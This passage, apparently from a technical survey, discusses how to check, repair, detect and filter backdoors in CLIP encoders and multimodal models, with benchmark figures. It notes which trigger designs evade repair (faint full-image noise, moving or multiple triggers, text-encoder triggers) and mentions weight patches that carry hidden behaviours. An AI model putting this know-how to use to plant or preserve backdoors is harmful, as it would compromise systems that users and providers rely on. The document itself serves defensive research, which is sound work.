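The client first retrains its classifier on vectors from the repaired encoder, since the old decision boundaries may no longer fit, and then classifies the flagged image. If the answer is still wrong, the client can cover the suspected trigger with a plain patch and classify the image again. If the classifier now gets it right, the encoder probably still reacts to the trigger. If the answer is still wrong, the image may just be hard to classify, which is common when a classifier gets a quarter of clean images wrong.

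A correct answer proves little, since even plain fine-tuning corrected the reported image in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

The next check needs a few hundred clean images that played no part in the repair. The defender pastes the recovered trigger onto them and runs them through both the old model and the repaired one. The old model serves as a control. If the pasted pixels don't fool it, they are not a working trigger, and a good result from the repaired model means nothing. If they do fool it, the repaired model's answers can be read as follows:

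- **Many images still get the target label.** The repair was too weak. The provider can train for longer, or subtract a larger multiple of the trigger vector.
- **Many images get some other wrong label**, more than without the trigger. The trigger still disturbs the feature vectors, although it no longer moves them to the attacker's class.
- **Nearly as many images get their true label as without the trigger.** The repair has passed this check.

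A provider without labels can make a similar comparison by measuring how similar each image's vectors are with and without the trigger.

Even if a reconstructed trigger no longer works on the repaired model, the attacker's own trigger may still work. When Abdelraheem and colleagues ran TBAR with a reconstructed trigger, the real attack's success rate kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's had reached zero, so part of the backdoor was still active at that point.

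Real triggered images are better evidence, so a defender should keep any that turn up later for testing and not use them in the repair. If none of n independent triggered images gets the target label, the attack's true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the backdoor fires on none of 300 triggered test images after a repair, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1%. With 30 images the limit is about 9.5%, and with one image it is 95%, so retesting the image from the original report can't show by itself that a repair has worked.

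### Variants of the trigger

A flagged image contains the trigger in one place and at one size, but the attacker may have used others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* tested backdoors with patches at six places and in several sizes. Patches 5 and 10 pixels wide worked less often than larger ones, but even a patch of 20 × 20 pixels covered less than 0.8% of the picture. The defender should therefore paste the recovered trigger in other places and at larger and smaller sizes, then compare the old and repaired models again.

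Liu and colleagues tested Mudjacking against attackers who choose their triggers to make recovery harder. These tests used a small image encoder (a ResNet18 trained without captions), not CLIP. The shape and colours of a single patch made little difference. The attack success rate after repair was between 2.39% and 3.66% for a white square, a square or triangle of random pixels, an apple logo and an emoji. Larger patches made the attack stronger before the repair, but the repair still worked.

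Other changes were harder to handle. In the table, "random-location repair" is a variant of Mudjacking that pastes the recovered trigger at a random place in each training image.

| Backdoor | Repair | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Accuracy on triggered inputs after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares in opposite corners | Standard | 100.00% | 3.78% | 67.58% | 76.49% |
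| Square at a random place | Standard | 100.00% | 41.43% | 28.42% | 76.60% |
| Square at a random place | Random-location | 100.00% | 3.50% | 65.26% | 76.36% |
| Blue or red square, random place | Random-location, one report | 97.31% | 38.42% | 35.23% | 76.07% |
| Blue or red square, random place | Random-location, two reports | 97.31% | 2.32% | 70.48% | 75.16% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | Standard | 83.14% | 59.82% | 18.43% | 75.40% |
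| Faint pattern over the whole image | Standard, with the exact trigger | 83.14% | 7.35% | 71.71% | 76.25% |

Clean accuracy is between 75% and 77% in every row, including the three where the repair largely failed.

The standard repair trains the encoder to ignore the trigger where it appeared in the flagged image. This only partly protects against the same trigger in other places, where the repair lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 41.43%. Pasting the trigger at random places during training lowered that rate to 3.50%.

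A defender with one flagged image doesn't know whether the attacker moves the trigger. The defender can use the random-location repair every time, since it covers both fixed and moving triggers and does only slightly worse on fixed ones. On a trigger that always sat in the same corner, it gave 75.85% clean accuracy and a 3.19% attack success rate, compared with 76.59% and 2.39% for the standard repair. Another option is to paste the recovered trigger at different places before the repair and see whether the backdoored encoder reacts.

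In this test the attacker used two triggers, a blue square on some pictures and a red one on others. The first report contained the blue square, so the repair targeted only that. If it had removed the blue trigger completely and left the red one untouched, the attack would still have worked about 49% of the time. The actual rate was 38.42%, which suggests that the repair also weakened the red trigger somewhat. After a second report, which contained the red square, the rate fell to 2.32%.

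Liu and colleagues conclude that a backdoor with n triggers needs n reports, one for each. After the first repair, pasting the blue square onto fresh images would not have revealed that the red square still worked. Trying other colours might have, but a defender can't try every possible pattern, and may learn of the red square only when someone flags a picture that contains it.

**Triggers for one class.** A source-specific backdoor is meant to work only on pictures from one class, such as cats. The one Liu and colleagues built was not very selective, succeeding on 64.38% of pictures from the chosen class and 37.33% of the others. The repair reduced these rates to 3.79% and 3.22%, while clean accuracy fell only from 75.33% to 75.19%. The drop in attack success makes sense because the generalizability loss trains the encoder to ignore the trigger on every clean image, and those images normally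 include the attacker's chosen class.

A more selective backdoor could be easy to miss in testing. Suppose there are nine equally common classes besides the target, and after a failed repair the trigger still works on every cat image and no others. The overall attack success rate would be only 11%, so the defender should count successes separately for each true class.

**Spread-out triggers.** When the trigger was a pair of squares in opposite corners, the repair reduced the attack success rate to 3.78%, but accuracy on triggered inputs stayed 8.9 points below clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the squares hide part of the object. This is plausible because two squares, each 10 pixels wide, cover about a fifth of an image at CIFAR-10's size (32 × 32 pixels).

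The test doesn't show what happens when either square alone can activate the backdoor. If the backdoor stays active when only one square is occluded, neither square will score highly, and the method could miss both. An attacker who knew this could repeat the trigger to avoid detection.

One trigger that survived the repair covered the whole image, changing every pixel by at most 0.01. Because no single region contained the trigger, occlusion recovered something that did not resemble it, and the attack still worked on 59.82% of images after the repair. When Liu and colleagues supplied the attacker's exact pattern, the same repair reduced the attack's success rate to 7.35% and raised accuracy on triggered inputs from 18.43% to 71.71%.

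This last comparison is the clearest evidence that the quality of the trigger limits Mudjacking, because the two runs used the same encoder, losses and attack and differed only in that quality. The random-location and two-trigger results support this, since both repairs worked once the training images showed the trigger as the attacker used it. When a repair fails on variants, the provider should look first at the recovered trigger and how it was pasted, because more training against the wrong pattern is unlikely to help.

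### Clean accuracy and repeated repairs

Measuring a repair's effect on clean accuracy requires more than one benchmark. RoCLIP, for example, lowered accuracy far more on CIFAR100 than on ImageNet.

The pattern of performance losses gives some idea of what went wrong. A drop on every task suggests that the repair was too strong or that there were too few clean images. A drop on one kind of picture suggests that the clean set contained little like it, and the provider can add some and repeat the repair. A drop only on the target class, such as bananas, means that the repair has weakened the model's recognition of real bananas as well as its response to the trigger. The provider may not know its clients' tasks, so it should also ask a few clients to test the repaired encoder before it replaces the old one.

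Repeated repairs add to the loss. The three successive repairs for the same white square lowered clean accuracy from 76.46% to 74.88% in total.

Another repair is worth this loss of clean accuracy mainly when the new report contains a new trigger. With the white square, the second and third repairs weakened the attack only slightly. With the blue and red squares, the second repair lowered the attack success rate by 36 points and clean accuracy by only 0.9 points.

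Before changing anything, a provider can test whether a newly reported picture contains a working trigger. It recovers the suspected trigger from the picture, pastes it onto fresh images, and measures how far it moves the vectors that the current encoder gives them. If the vectors barely move, the reported error is probably an ordinary mistake or left over from the old backdoor, and the provider may do better to leave the encoder alone.

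The losses may build up over successive repairs because the locality loss limits only the change made by each one. If a second repair uses the repaired encoder as its reference, that reference includes the small shifts from the first. Comparing every repair with the original encoder's clean vectors might limit the drift, but this seems to be untested.

### Every way the model is used

Developers use CLIP's two encoders separately or together, and a backdoor that does nothing in one use may still work in another. In *Beyond Native Success*, an audit published in June 2026, Xiang, Yang and Jiang kept each backdoored model fixed and tested whether the attack still worked across different uses.

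They reproduced five known attacks and added one of their own, BadTextTower. All the models were CLIP ViT-B/32, and the main tests used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so chance alone would give a success rate of about 10% in the two classification columns. The last column covers systems that reorder a fixed list of pictures to match a text query. It shows how much more often the attacker's target ranks first when the query contains the trigger.

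| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image vectors | Image-text retrieval | Reordering by text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% | n/a |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.01% | n/a |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% | n/a |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 9.73% | 100.00% | 0.10% | n/a |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | n/a | 0.09% | −2.5 points |
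| BadTextTower | n/a | n/a | n/a | +96.5 points |

The first three attacks almost always succeed in classification and almost never in retrieval. A provider who tested a repair only on retrieval could approve a model that still misclassifies almost every triggered image.

Xiang and colleagues located each backdoor by combining encoders from clean and backdoored models. BadEncoder's success rate was 99.98% with a backdoored image encoder and a clean text encoder, and 9.88% with the reverse combination. Results were nearly the same for Carlini and Terzis's attack and for Liang's BadCLIP. The backdoor is therefore in the image encoder for these attacks, even though two of them also involve text during training. This supports Mudjacking's approach of changing only the image encoder.

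BadTextTower is the opposite case, in which the attacker changes only the text encoder. Putting the meaningless word "xbtd" before a query about cars makes it behave like a query about aeroplanes. In the main test, 99.1% of aeroplane pictures matched the altered car query. In a search through ordinary captioned photographs, the trigger raised the share of queries that ranked the attacker's target first by 52.5 percentage points. The image encoder remained clean, and the attack's success rate through image vectors alone was 0.17%.

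Testing with triggered pictures would not find this backdoor, and repairing the image encoder would not remove it. Poisoning captions alone does not seem to produce such a backdoor easily. ToxicTextCLIP poisons captions, but swapping its encoders showed no clear effect in either one, and adding its trigger to a query made the target slightly less likely to come first.

The attack by Bai and colleagues depends on both its image trigger and its trained prompts. It succeeded every time when both were present and about 10% of the time when either was missing. The audit lists the 100% in the table as a result for reused image vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% rate when the prompts are missing. That test probably still used the attack's prompts. If so, a developer who takes only the image encoder would not inherit this backdoor, and the right repair is to discard the prompts.

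An "n/a" entry means that the trigger cannot enter the system (a patch on a picture cannot appear in a text query, for example) or that the attacker has no defined goal there. Xiang and colleagues keep these cases separate from a success rate of zero. A provider's test report should do the same, and should not count them as passes.

If a repaired model fails in only some uses, the provider can swap encoders in the same way to find which one still needs work. This requires a clean encoder compatible with the suspect one. A provider who repaired a republished copy of OpenAI's CLIP could use the original, but then replacing the model would be simpler than repairing it. If no clean original exists, the provider can at least test every use its clients rely on.

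The audit is a limited guide to repair because it tested only unrepaired models, covered one size of CLIP, and used mostly one small benchmark. It also leaves out generative models, so a provider whose encoder feeds a model like LLaVA has to check that model's written answers separately.

### Backdoors that return and backdoors nobody has tested

A repaired model can pass all these checks and still be easy to infect again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that a very low attack success rate does not guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone, because an attacker may be able to reactivate what is left.

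Yang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA by training repaired models on between 10 and 500 new poisoned examples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 examples, while the rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The provider should therefore repeat the trigger tests whenever it trains a repaired model on new data that it can't fully trust. (Backdoors designed to appear only after later fine-tuning are a separate problem.)

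The source of a repair also matters, because a weight patch can deliver the promised improvement and still carry a hidden triggered behaviour of its own. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) demonstrated this with a language model.

Published tests cover patches, noise, warps and patterns that differ from image to image, as well as models with several backdoors and backdoors with more than one target. But Mudjacking's hardest tests all used the small ResNet18, so it is unknown how well its random-location variant would work on CLIP. TBAR did remove backdoors triggered by randomly placed patches from CLIP, but mostly using the attacker's real trigger.

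The repair literature doesn't seem to cover backdoors in CLIP's text encoder, such as BadTextTower. Liu and colleagues repaired backdoors with text triggers, but in BERT, which handles only text. The gap probably reflects the attacks that were available to test. *Neural Antidote* (2025), the paper that introduced class-wise prompt tuning, observed that existing attacks worked mainly by changing image features.

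The other is the programmable backdoor in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026). In this attack on LLaVA, the attacker can use triggers that never appeared in the poisoned training data, and the model still performs about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks. If every new trigger needed its own report, as in the test with blue and red squares, a defender could never finish repairing such a model. A repair that removes the general mechanism might do better, as might OrthoPurify, which doesn't need to know the trigger, but there are no results for either.

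A
 real object placed in front of the camera as a trigger is a borderline case. It looks different from every angle, so pasting one copy of it onto clean pictures may not be enough. Liu and colleagues used a digitally pasted logo and emoji to stand in for physical objects. *TMT* (2026) reports preliminary repairs of models that control robots, including one with a backdoor that responds to an object in the scene. In a demonstration of that attack, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of the carrot it was told to fetch. After repair, the model completed 94.6% of its tasks when no trigger was present.

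## Repair compared with detecting and blocking triggered inputs

A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and handle triggered images as they arrive. A detection-only defence rejects suspicious images, so the user gets no answer. Other defences remove the trigger from the image before the model processes it, or correct the model's internal activations while it generates the answer. None of these defences removes the backdoor, so they must run for as long as the model is in use.

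### Rejecting suspicious images

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered images by comparing each one with two sets of texts. GPT-4 writes several sentences describing each class, for example the colour and shape of a goldfish. It also writes a short unrelated sentence, which the defender adds to the class name, so "A photo of a goldfish" might be followed by text about sunlight on a city street.

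A clean picture tends to match the real descriptions noticeably better than the spoiled ones. With a triggered picture, the choice of text makes less difference, probably because its vector mostly reflects the trigger, a pattern that no description mentions. The score for an image x is

Ω(x) = Σⱼ [ sim(f(x), dⱼ) − sim(f(x), rⱼ) ]

where dⱼ is the average vector of the descriptions of class j, and rⱼ is the vector of the class name with the unrelated sentence. The sum covers all classes because the defender doesn't know the true one. Suppose the average difference is 0.05 for a clean picture and 0.01 for a triggered one. Over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the scores are 50 and 10, and a threshold of 30 would separate them.

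Niu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On CLIP ViT-B/32, BDetCLIP scored 0.930 against the BadNets attack and 0.963 against the Blended attack. It checked 50,000 images in just over three minutes, about 4 milliseconds each. TeCo, an older method that distorts each image in many ways, took more than ten hours.

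BDetCLIP did much worse against the BadCLIP attack with the optimised patch, scoring 0.694. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the input and checks how much the predicted label varies, scored 0.794 on the same attack but often did worse than random guessing on others.

The defender scores n clean images and uses the lowest score as the threshold. A new clean image has about a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below all of them, so 100 clean images should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Using more images lowers the threshold and lets more triggered images through. The AUROC scores do not show how many would get through at that threshold.

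*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues) uses a similar idea, called Trap on Text, for models that write answers. The defender replaces every token of the user's question with a random one and runs the model again on the same picture. A clean model usually gives a different answer and becomes less certain, but a visual trigger makes a backdoored model give the attacker's answer whatever the question is.

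Trap on Text rejects an input if it passes two tests. The two answers must share a phrase of some minimum length, and the model's average uncertainty must hardly change. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for one output token is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible tokens v

The method needs the second test because a clean model could describe the same dog in both answers. However, if the trigger only adds a phrase to an otherwise normal caption, scrambling the question may make the rest of the caption less certain, and the method could miss the attack.

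### Cleaning the image

Rejecting triggered inputs lowers the attack success rate, but every rejected image counts as incorrect in the accuracy on triggered inputs. Rejecting an input is not acceptable in some systems. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't ignore a traffic sign just because someone has put a sticker on it.

CLIPGuard, the method by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy that masks one grid cell at a time, removes the suspected trigger and lets CLIP classify the rest:

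1. Mask each grid cell in turn, and measure how far the image's vector moves.
2. Run a segmentation model on the most sensitive cells to outline separate regions.
3. Replace each region with plausible background, and score it by how far the vector moves and how much the image's similarity to its best-matching texts falls.
4. Keep the replacement for every region that scores above a threshold, and classify the resulting image.

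CLIPGuard needs only the vectors that CLIP returns. On STL10, it lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 90.04% to 83.95%. This may be partly because removing a real object has the same two effects as removing a trigger. If the method paints over the dog in a picture of a dog, the vector moves and the picture no longer matches "dog".

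The paper does not report accuracy on triggered inputs, so it is unclear how often the model gives a cleaned image its true label. Recovering that label is the main reason to clean an image instead of rejecting it.

The CLIPGuard paper's comparison with repairs is also hard to trust. For BadCLIP on ImageNet, its figures without a defence and after PAR are the same as those Singh and colleagues published for a ResNet-50 tested on all of ImageNet, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report testing a ViT-B/16 on a ten-class subset. Some of the repair results may therefore come from different models than the CLIPGuard results. Two of the paper's tables also give different figures for CLIPGuard's clean accuracy in one test (52.37% and 58.37%).

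*PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, cleans images inside generative models. They found that a backdoored model pays unusually strong attention to the trigger, especially in its later layers. (Attention is the weight a model gives each token when it computes the next step.) In every layer, PurMM uses K-means to select the image tokens that receive the most attention. It then takes only the selected tokens that are at or next to one selected in the later half of the layers, sets their features to zero, and has the model answer again.

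Unlike CLIPGuard's tests, theirs also measure performance on triggered images after cleaning, which the last two columns of the table show. The scores are percentages of correct answers on ScienceQA and IconQA, two sets of questions about pictures.

| Model and task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy before | Triggered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55% → 0.84% | 87.26% → 84.63% | 0.35% | 83.94% |
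| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40% → 4.04% | 82.30% → 80.07% | 11.11% | 72.56% |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47% → 8.53% | 97.92% → 90.33% | n/a | n/a |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07% → 31.52% | 97.21% → 93.94% | n/a | n/a |

After cleaning, LLaVA answers ScienceQA questions about triggered pictures almost as well as questions about clean ones. This is the best evidence that cleaning can recover the right answer, but the task was fairly easy because the trigger was a black square covering only 0.4% of the picture. On InternVL, nearly a third of the attacks on IconQA still worked.

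PurMM lowers accuracy on clean pictures because it removes part of many of them. As in Mudjacking, K-means selects part of a picture even when there is no trigger.

PurMM still worked when one picture contained several triggers. With three triggers at random places, the attack success rate after cleaning was 3.57%. The tests used only small, localised triggers, so they don't show whether PurMM works on noise spread over the whole picture.

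Some older methods clean the entire image without looking for the trigger. ZIP blurs the image and regenerates it with an image-generating model. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy on ScienceQA from 87.26% to 73.53%, and the attack still worked 74.91% of the time. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the edges, which takes 3 to 5 milliseconds. When Ahlers and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers, accuracy on triggered inputs ranged from 4.14% to 91.73%, depending on the attack and dataset.

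### Correcting internal activations

Like TBAR, FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) by Ahlers and colleagues subtracts a backdoor's direction. But FIRE subtracts it from the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for one image, and leaves the weights unchanged.

If the defender knows the trigger t, they can paste it onto N clean images v and average the change it causes in a layer's activations h:

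b = (1/N) Σ [ h(v ⊕ t) − h(v) ]

When a flagged image x arrives, the model computes h(x), subtracts b, and continues through the remaining layers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can estimate b by comparing the average activations of the flagged images with those of clean images and of blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged images.

FIRE was tested on small image classifiers, not CLIP, with seven attacks on each of three combinations of model and dataset. With the true trigger and the best choice of layer, accuracy on triggered inputs came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 cases, and the largest gap was 13.4 points. Accuracy depended heavily on which layer was corrected. For WaNet on one model, it was 13.33% with the first layer tested, 7.30% with the second and 89.69% with the third.

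Without access to the trigger, the method starts poorly and improves as flagged images arrive. For BadNets on the same model, it correctly labeled 22.56% of triggered images that came first in the stream and 86.22% of those that came tenth. ShrinkPad correctly labeled 67.43% from the start. A defender with only one flagged image may therefore do better to recover the trigger and use it to estimate the direction from clean images before the next attack. Ahlers and colleagues suggest doing this with a reconstructed trigger, but their tests with paired images used the real trigger.

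FIRE takes 11 to 27 milliseconds per image but relies on a separate detector to flag the images. If the detector flags a clean image by mistake, subtracting b would correct for a change that never happened. FIRE tries several layers in order and returns the first label that differs from the original. If the clean image's original label was correct, any new label must be wrong.

When 20% of the flagged images were clean, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell from 72.78% to 68.52%. The estimated direction therefore still works with some false alarms, but this result does not measure the errors FIRE causes on the clean images.

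### Access, cost and protection

The table compares the four approaches.

| | Rejecting | Cleaning | Correcting activations | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Image and text vectors (BDetCLIP) or answers with token probabilities (Trap on Text) | Image and text vectors (CLIPGuard) or attention and token features (PurMM) | Activations and a separate detector | The weights, and clean or triggered data |
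| Extra cost per query | About 4 ms (BDetCLIP) or a second answer (Trap on Text) | About 1 s (CLIPGuard) or a second answer (PurMM) | 11–27 ms plus the detector (FIRE) | None |
| Result for a triggered image | No answer | An answer based on the cleaned image | A corrected label, if the direction is right | A normal answer, if the repair worked |
| Effect of a false alarm | A clean image gets no answer | A clean image loses some detail | A correct label may become wrong | No false alarms, but lower clean accuracy |
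| Who is protected | Users whose images pass through the filter | Users whose images pass through the cleaner | Users of the modified service | Everyone who installs the repaired model |

The times come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For a service that handles a million images a day, BDetCLIP would need about an hour on the eight-GPU machine used in its paper. CLIPGuard took 0.95 seconds per ImageNet picture with an 8 × 8 grid. At that rate, a million pictures would take eleven GPUs a full day. A 4 × 4 grid reduced the time to 0.54 seconds, but it raised the attack success rate in the same test from 3.14% to 10.87%.

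The choice between repair and filtering often depends on access to the model. A client that receives only image vectors from a cloud service can't change the encoder's weights or activations. It also can't run BDetCLIP or CLIPGuard unless the service returns text vectors too. The provider may therefore have to run the filter, which would protect all its clients at once.

People who have downloaded the encoder remain exposed to the backdoor no matter what filter the provider runs. A repaired encoder can protect them too, but only if they install it.

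A filter that uses only image vectors also misses some backdoors. *CLIP-Inspector* points out that an attacker who tampers with trained prompts can shift the text vectors and leave the image vectors largely unaffected. BDetCLIP uses both image and text vectors, and a version modified to include the learned prompt detected Bai and colleagues' prompt-based attack with an AUROC of 0.977.

### The break-even rate of false alarms

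A filter doesn't change the model's accuracy on the clean images it accepts, but the clean images it rejects get no answer. A filter's false alarms can therefore be compared with the clean accuracy lost in a repair.

Suppose the unrepaired model has clean accuracy A and the repaired one has clean accuracy B. If the filter rejects a share f of clean images, regardless of whether the model would have classified them correctly, the share that gets a correct answer is (1 − f)A. The filter costs as much as the repair when (1 − f)A = B, so

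f = 1 − B/A

When TBAR removed the BadNets backdoor from ViT-B/32, clean accuracy fell from 61.69% to 59.28%, a loss of 241 correct answers per 10,000 clean images. A filter in front of the unrepaired model would lose about as many if it rejected clean images at random at a break-even rate of 3.9% (1 − 59.28/61.69).

The break-even rate depends heavily on the repair.

| Repair | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Break-even false-alarm rate |
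|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR, ViT-L/14, BadNets | 74.89% | 74.16% | 1.0% |
| Mudjacking, OpenAI's CLIP, STL10 | 96.70% | 95.65% | 1.1% |
| TBAR, ViT-B/32, BadNets | 61.69% | 59.28% | 3.9% |
| CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32, BadNets | 61.69% | 51.41% | 16.7% |

A defender who has recovered the trigger can use one of the repairs that lose less accuracy on clean images, so a filter has to be very accurate to match them. Without the trigger, the defender may have to use a repair like CleanCLIP, and a filter that rejects one clean image in ten would still preserve more correct answers than that repair.

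The calculation assumes that the filter rejects easy and difficult images equally often. If it mostly rejects odd pictures that the model would have misclassified, it can raise more false alarms for the same loss of accuracy. For example, if the model would have classified only 40% of the rejected clean images correctly, the 2.41-point loss corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 6.0% instead of 3.9%.

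The formula also treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. A refusal is often better, because the user knows something went wrong and can ask a person to look at the image. In a system that has to act immediately, a refusal may be just as bad or worse.

More importantly, the break-even rate covers only clean images. It doesn't show how many triggered images the filter catches at that rate. BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.930 for BadNets on ViT-B/32 allows a rough estimate. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow two bell curves of equal width, the share of triggered images caught is

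Φ( √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With f at 3.9%, this comes to about 63%. More than a third of triggered images would get through, whereas TBAR with the real trigger left an attack success rate of 0.38%. To catch 95% of them, the filter would have to reject about a third of clean images. The real scores may not follow bell curves, but the estimate shows that an AUROC above 0.9 can still leave a filter well short of a good repair. With an AUROC of 0.990, which BDetCLIP reached for BadNets on a ResNet-50 with "ant" as the target, the same formula gives about 94% at the break-even rate.

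False alarms also create work if a person reviews every rejected image. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the filter catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Out of a million images, it would flag 100 triggered ones and about 39,000 clean ones, so the reviewer would look at about 390 clean images for every real attack. In Niu and colleagues' main tests, 30% of the images contained a trigger. That share has little effect on the AUROC, but triggered images might be much rarer in real use.

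### One direct comparison

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested a filter and a repair against the same attack in *Poison-then-Hide*. The attacker publishes an encoder whose backdoor stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder for a related task, even if the fine-tuning data is entirely clean. They tested the defences on models fine-tuned to sort satellite and aerial images into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target class.

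The filter was DeDe, which trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their feature vectors and rejects an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original. On CLIP, it lowered the attack success rate from 53.42% to 6.97%, but it accepted only 11.08% of clean images. On a ResNet-50, it lowered the attack success rate from 87.05% to 17.68% and accepted 21.19% of clean images.

DeDe achieved these reductions by rejecting most images, both clean and triggered. Among the triggered images it accepted, the attack succeeded on 65.95% for CLIP and 95.56% for the ResNet-50. Dividing the overall success rates by these figures shows that DeDe accepted about 10.6% and 18.5% of triggered images, close to its acceptance rates for clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

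Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector's repair to models with fine-tuned encoders. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. After repair, the attack success rate was 2.15% and clean accuracy was 95.07%, compared with 95.10% for the CLIP models in the DeDe test. A filter would break even with the repair if it rejected about 0.03% of clean images, but DeDe rejected 89%.

The remaining 2.15% attack success rate may come from pictures that actually show the target class, which Jin and colleagues include in the rate, rather than from a backdoor. With 45 equally common classes, those pictures make up about 2.2% of the test set, so a clean model would score about the same.

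The comparison is clear for these two methods, but it does not show that repair is better than filtering in general. Jin and colleagues tested neither BDetCLIP nor CLIPGuard. They describe CLIP-Inspector as a specialised defence that works only on CLIP, and they had to adapt it for use outside the prompt-tuned models it was designed for.

Other repairs did badly against the same attack. MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model against it, lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% without weakening the backdoor. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy, but the attack still worked 81.50% of the time. MIMIC, which trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean one, cut the attack success rate to below 4%, but the rate rose again after fine-tuning on clean data, to 47.49% in one test. Jin and colleagues report no such test for CLIP-Inspector,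 so it is unknown whether its repair would last.

### Blocking first, then repairing

The choice depends mainly on who controls the weights and whether users can do without an answer. Rejection suits a client that can't change the model and can send doubtful images to a person. Cleaning is better if the user needs an answer, the trigger is a small patch, and an extra second per image is acceptable. Correcting activations is faster, but FIRE hasn't been tested on CLIP, so it remains experimental for the models discussed here.

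Repair is the better long-term choice for a provider with many clients, especially if other people download the encoder. It is most attractive when the provider has recovered a working trigger, because it then reduces clean accuracy only slightly. If the trigger is faint noise or an optimised patch that the provider can't recover, a good filter may reduce clean accuracy less than a repair would. But BadCLIP, the hardest attack to repair without the trigger, is also the one BDetCLIP detects worst.

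A provider can use a filter to block triggered inputs while it trains and tests a repair. The filter can start working on the day someone reports the first triggered image. If the trigger is a fixed patch, searching incoming images for its recovered pixels may be enough at first, though an attacker could get past this by changing the patch.

Blocking also gives the provider more real triggered images for testing the repair than a single report does. These images may reveal a second trigger, such as the red square that the first report did not cover in Mudjacking's test with two colours.

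The filter should stay in place while clients move to the repaired encoder. Some will need time to retrain their classifiers, and until then the provider may have to run the old encoder alongside the new one.

A filter may work better after a repair. Niu and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to a model with the BadCLIP backdoor. The repair largely failed, leaving an attack success rate of 90.2%, but the AUROC of the BDetCLIP filter rose from 0.694 to 0.909. They do not explain the improvement, which comes from a single test with one target class. Even so, a partial repair could be worth keeping if it makes the remaining attacks easier to detect.

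Running both defences combines their drawbacks. For example, if a filter rejects 1% of clean images and the repaired model has 59.28% clean accuracy, 58.69% of clean images get a correct answer. The provider should also set the filter's threshold again after the repair, because the repair changes the vectors that the filter's scores depend on.

Once the repair has passed its tests, the provider can set the filter to record suspicious images without rejecting them, so that it no longer blocks clean images by mistake. A person can then review a sample of the recorded images, starting with the lowest scores. If one contains a new trigger that works on the repaired encoder, the provider can start blocking again and use the image for the next repair.
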